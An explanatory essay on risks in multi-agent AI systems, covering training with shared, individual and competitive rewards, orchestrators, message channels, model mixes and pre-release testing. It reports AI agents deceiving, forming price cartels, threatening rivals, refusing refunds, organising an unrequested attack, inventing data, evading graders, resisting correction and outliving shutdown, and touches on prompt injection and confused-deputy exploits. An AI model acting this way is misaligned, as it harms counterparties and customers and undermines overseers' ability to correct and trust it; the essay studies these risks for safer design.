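OpenAI trains its models to delegate work and exchange messages, and this seems to have helped its agents organise an attack that nobody had asked for. But designers also want these habits in legitimate teams. An agent that readily accepts jobs from other agents helps the team complete its assignment, but it also helps when another agent gives it a job outside that assignment, such as part of an attack.

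An agent that sticks to its goal and distrusts unfamiliar agents is harder to recruit or cheat, but it may be slower to accept a compromise or to believe the only agent that has a decisive fact. Anderson describes tensions between avoiding miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and cautions against concentrating on collusion just because the recent incidents involved it.

Some improvements reduce both risks. For example, Mythos 5 did best of the Claude models both at discounting a lying source and at using facts that only one agent had. The trade-off is sharpest when a developer changes a general tendency, such as how readily an agent defers, across all situations.

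### Three ways to train agents together

When agents share one reward, training favours those that fit in with the group. According to Anderson, the only such training developers have made public is subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out jobs for an orchestrator. OpenAI believes this training was important in making its agents defer to one another. Anderson adds that limits on tokens and turns pressure agents to communicate briefly, which could produce a shorthand that people can't follow.

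The evidence on deference is fairly good for a single case. It includes OpenAI's own account and the rise in unauthorised communication during one training run, but no comparison with an otherwise identical model that didn't receive the training. Anderson gives no example of the shorthand. Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also coordinated across separate tests, and Anderson would find this less worrying if similar training explains it than if the agents discovered by themselves that coordination is a generally useful strategy.

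If a team of ten agents succeeds under a shared reward, training reinforces what all ten did, even if one did nothing. To avoid this, a developer may reward each agent for its own contribution. Anderson expects individual rewards to encourage free-riding, false claims of credit and concealment, since an agent may hide its work to stop others from taking credit for it.

How the developer measures contribution can affect whether agents share what they learn. Suppose agents A and B search the same code for flaws, and A works out a better technique. If A keeps it secret, A finds 20 flaws and B finds 10. If A shares it, B's count rises to 18, but A's falls to 18 because B now finds some flaws before A does. Rewarding each agent for its own finds therefore favours secrecy, even though sharing raises the total from 30 to 36.

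The developer could instead reward A with the team's total minus what B would find alone, say 12. A then earns 18 if it keeps secrets and 24 if it shares. The 12 doesn't depend on what A does, so A's reward rises whenever the team's total does. But measuring contributions this way for ten agents takes ten extra runs, each leaving out one agent.

Anderson bases his concerns about individual rewards on reasoning about incentives and cites no experiment. The closest evidence is from a simulated warehouse, where Huang and colleagues scored agents individually and some left their assigned roles. Those agents were responding to instructions, so the result doesn't show how training with individual rewards would change their behaviour.

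Competitive training rewards an agent for doing better than others, for example by making more money. It can teach an agent to bargain well and avoid exploitation, but Anderson warns that it may also encourage conflict, exploitative strategies and attempts to gain power over other agents. An agent that has learned to resist its rivals might also resist correction by people. A business simulation with Claude models provides some evidence of exploitative behaviour, but the effect on whether agents accept correction is still conjecture.

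Adding a grader that penalises bad behaviour may not solve these problems. Suppose an obvious lie raises an agent's reward by 10, the grader catches it half the time and the penalty is 30. The lie then lowers the agent's reward by 5 on average. A subtler lie that adds 6 but is caught only 10% of the time raises the reward by 3 on average. Training would remove the obvious lies and reinforce the subtle ones. Anderson expects this pattern whenever bad behaviour still brings high reward, and fears that agents might collude to hide it from the grader.

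### Training Claude to resist other agents

In Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine businesses, Claude models lied, formed price cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 partly explains this. The previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to dishonesty and other misaligned behaviour, so it removed the training for Opus 4.8.

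Opus 4.8 behaved better but fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals. The table shows each model's final balance in Vending-Bench 2, where every model again started with $500. The effort setting controls how much computation a model spends on its answers.

| Model | Maximum effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, with the training | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8, without it | $2,992 | $5,787 |

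The final balance was 73% lower at maximum effort and 27% lower at high effort, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Anthropic also found Opus 4.8 somewhat more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection (hidden instructions in text that an agent reads), though safeguards closed the gap in practice. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Mowshowitz suspects that removing the training caused the added vulnerability.

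Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no examples of the deception or power-seeking the company had seen before, but the new model still took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models had. Anderson's claim that the bad behaviour disappeared once Anthropic removed the training is therefore too strong.

The case is also weaker evidence against robustness training than it first appears, because Anthropic removed the robustness training and the business training together, and the comparison can't show which of them led to the lies. The two models may also differ in other ways. A clean test would train copies of one model on each kind of material separately.

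The improvement didn't last. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported a return of deceptive negotiation and power-seeking. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

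TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 set a record on Vending-Bench while inventing supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes it as the company's most aligned model so far on an automated audit of behaviour. A model can evidently behave well on average across many situations and still behave badly in a competitive one.

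In May, Anthropic was working on training that would improve business skills while keeping the model honest. Either Fable 5 and Opus 5 received such training and it didn't work well enough, or something else in their training must have brought the behaviour back. But a model may not need to be dishonest to succeed. Opus 4.8 also lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and when Andon Labs later put both models up against Fable 5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion.

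### A central orchestrator

Designers face similar trade-offs when they decide how to connect agents. Suppose three workers each do one part of a task, and each makes a mistake 10% of the time. If nobody checks their work, all three parts are right 73% of the time. An orchestrator that corrects four in five mistakes raises this to 94%. If the orchestrator also gets the plan wrong 5% of the time, the figure falls to 89%. That is still much better than having no orchestrator, but nearly half of the remaining failures come from its plans, and a bad plan can spoil all three parts at once.

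Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a chain in which one agent planned, a second carried out the plan and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

Workers that follow an orchestrator's instructions may also follow an impostor's. An agent that lacks permission to do something sends a request to an agent that has it, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing an agent's permissions each time work passes to another agent and checking the authority for every sensitive action. These checks take some of the time that delegation was meant to save. Even shutting down the orchestrator may not stop the workers it started.

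### Open channels

Messages let agents share what they know, but they also let sellers agree on prices. One compromise is to allow only messages with a fixed format. In an example from Reid and colleagues, an assistant asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. If the request is a free-form message, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the request is a form, the departure airport and cabin class are visibly blank, so the booking agent asks for them.

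A form also leaves less room for private data. Reid and colleagues cite work by Mireshghallah and colleagues, who found that older models leaked private information in roughly 40% of tasks that involved summarising meetings, even when explicitly told to protect privacy. But a form has no field for a fact its designer didn't anticipate, and a group with a hidden profile needs that kind of fact. A form also won't stop all collusion, since Anthropic's sellers matched prices through a public listings board.

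A shared forum involves the same trade-off. Anthropic suggests one for agents to agree on rules for a crowded resource, but OpenAI's agents used a message board to organise their attack. The risk depends mainly on whether people know the forum exists, can read it and can shut it down. Closing every forum would leave agents without a legitimate way to coordinate, and could encourage them to find a hidden one.

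### A mix of models

Using different models makes it less likely that every agent fails in the same way, but the benefit is limited. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (cited by Reid and colleagues) evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree 33% of the time.

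Reid and colleagues also describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked a Claude model to find it. The Claude model created an empty file with a suitable name, which the other agents took as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't help because they all trusted the same file. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, would have been more useful.

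Variety can also make coordination harder. The simulated drivers failed to coordinate because their traffic conventions clashed, though both were copies of one model. The evidence that variety disrupts collusion is better, since mismatched sellers charged less in the experiments by Keppo and colleagues. An agent that struggles to predict a rival seller may also struggle to predict a teammate.

It therefore makes sense to use different models only for some roles. Agents that edit the same files may work better if they share a model and its tendencies, while an agent that checks their work should run on a different one. Anderson also recommends that monitors come from a different model family, a practice he describes as unusual.

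### One organisation or several

A designer can make these choices only for agents they have authority over. Reid and colleagues therefore classify a system by the weakest set of rules that binds any two of its agents.

| Setting | Basis for trust | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | All the agents come from the same organisation | That organisation |
| Several organisations share a set of rules | The shared rules and whoever runs them | Each organisation for its own agents, and the shared body for the rest |
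| Agents meet in an open environment | Verification, if there is any | Each organisation for itself, with voluntary standards |

A single organisation can use every control described above. It can require forms, limit permissions, choose the models and check the final result against the user's original request. It can also log each agent's actions, trace where an error began and return the system to an earlier state. But some failures have no single cause to find, even with complete logs, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

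When several organisations run agents, none can inspect or reconfigure the others'. Each has to rely on contracts or a platform's terms, and on shared infrastructure such as a register of agents' identities, common logs and a reputation system. In an open environment there may be no agreement, so Reid and colleagues advise treating other agents as untrusted by default, and containing and verifying every interaction.

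An organisation can move from one setting to another without noticing. Suppose a shop builds an assistant to handle refund requests from people, and governs it as an internal system. If a customer sends an AI agent to ask for a refund, the shop's assistant is dealing with an agent the shop doesn't control. The shop's logs and permissions still cover its own assistant, but the shop can't limit what the customer's agent claims or how many requests it sends.

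Organisations may also disagree about which risk to reduce. When a buying or selling agent lies to the other, the lying agent's owner gains at the other company's expense, unless one company owns both agents and the gain and loss cancel out. The vending-machine results suggest the temptation to allow such lies could be strong, because Opus 4.7 earned more than its more honest successor. A company that chose the more honest model could lose money to competitors that didn't, so each company has a reason to want rules that bind everyone.

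### Testing groups before release

Developers publish few tests of groups of agents before they release a model. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic capability tests in the Opus 5 card, but Anthropic had already included tests of that kind in the Opus 4.8 card in May.

Both cards report how teams perform on web research and programming. In one arrangement, a lead agent can start up to 20 subagents and run at most four at once. Each subagent sees the lead's instructions but not the original task. Anthropic compares the teams with a single agent on score, time and tokens used. These tests show whether teams do better than a single agent, but they aren't designed to reveal whether agents will collude, fight over a resource or persuade one another to break a rule.

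Vending-Bench comes closer to testing such conduct. Anthropic discussed Opus 4.8's behaviour on the benchmark in that model's system card, and reported a result in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Opus 5 card's table of contents lists no Vending-Bench test. Ten days after Anthropic published that card, TechRepublic reported that Opus 5 had invented bids and broken truces.

The Anthropic risk assessment behind these cards also begins with "capability evaluations of individual models". These can miss what agents gain from one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents used exploits that other agents had found, and might have failed without them. A test of one agent also can't show how a group will change over several days.

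In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributes the change, which its August 2026 Risk Report discusses, to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic has since released another card, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the May and July cards may already be out of date.

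Anthropic's researchers have already built experiments on price-fixing, lying sources and conflicting instructions, and could improve testing by running them on each new model before its release. Groups that mix different models are harder to test because there are so many combinations. Five models can form 70 different groups of four if a model can appear more than once, even before anyone varies the instructions or the communication channels. Developers would have to concentrate on the combinations customers are most likely to use, and keep monitoring groups after release to cover the combinations they didn't test.
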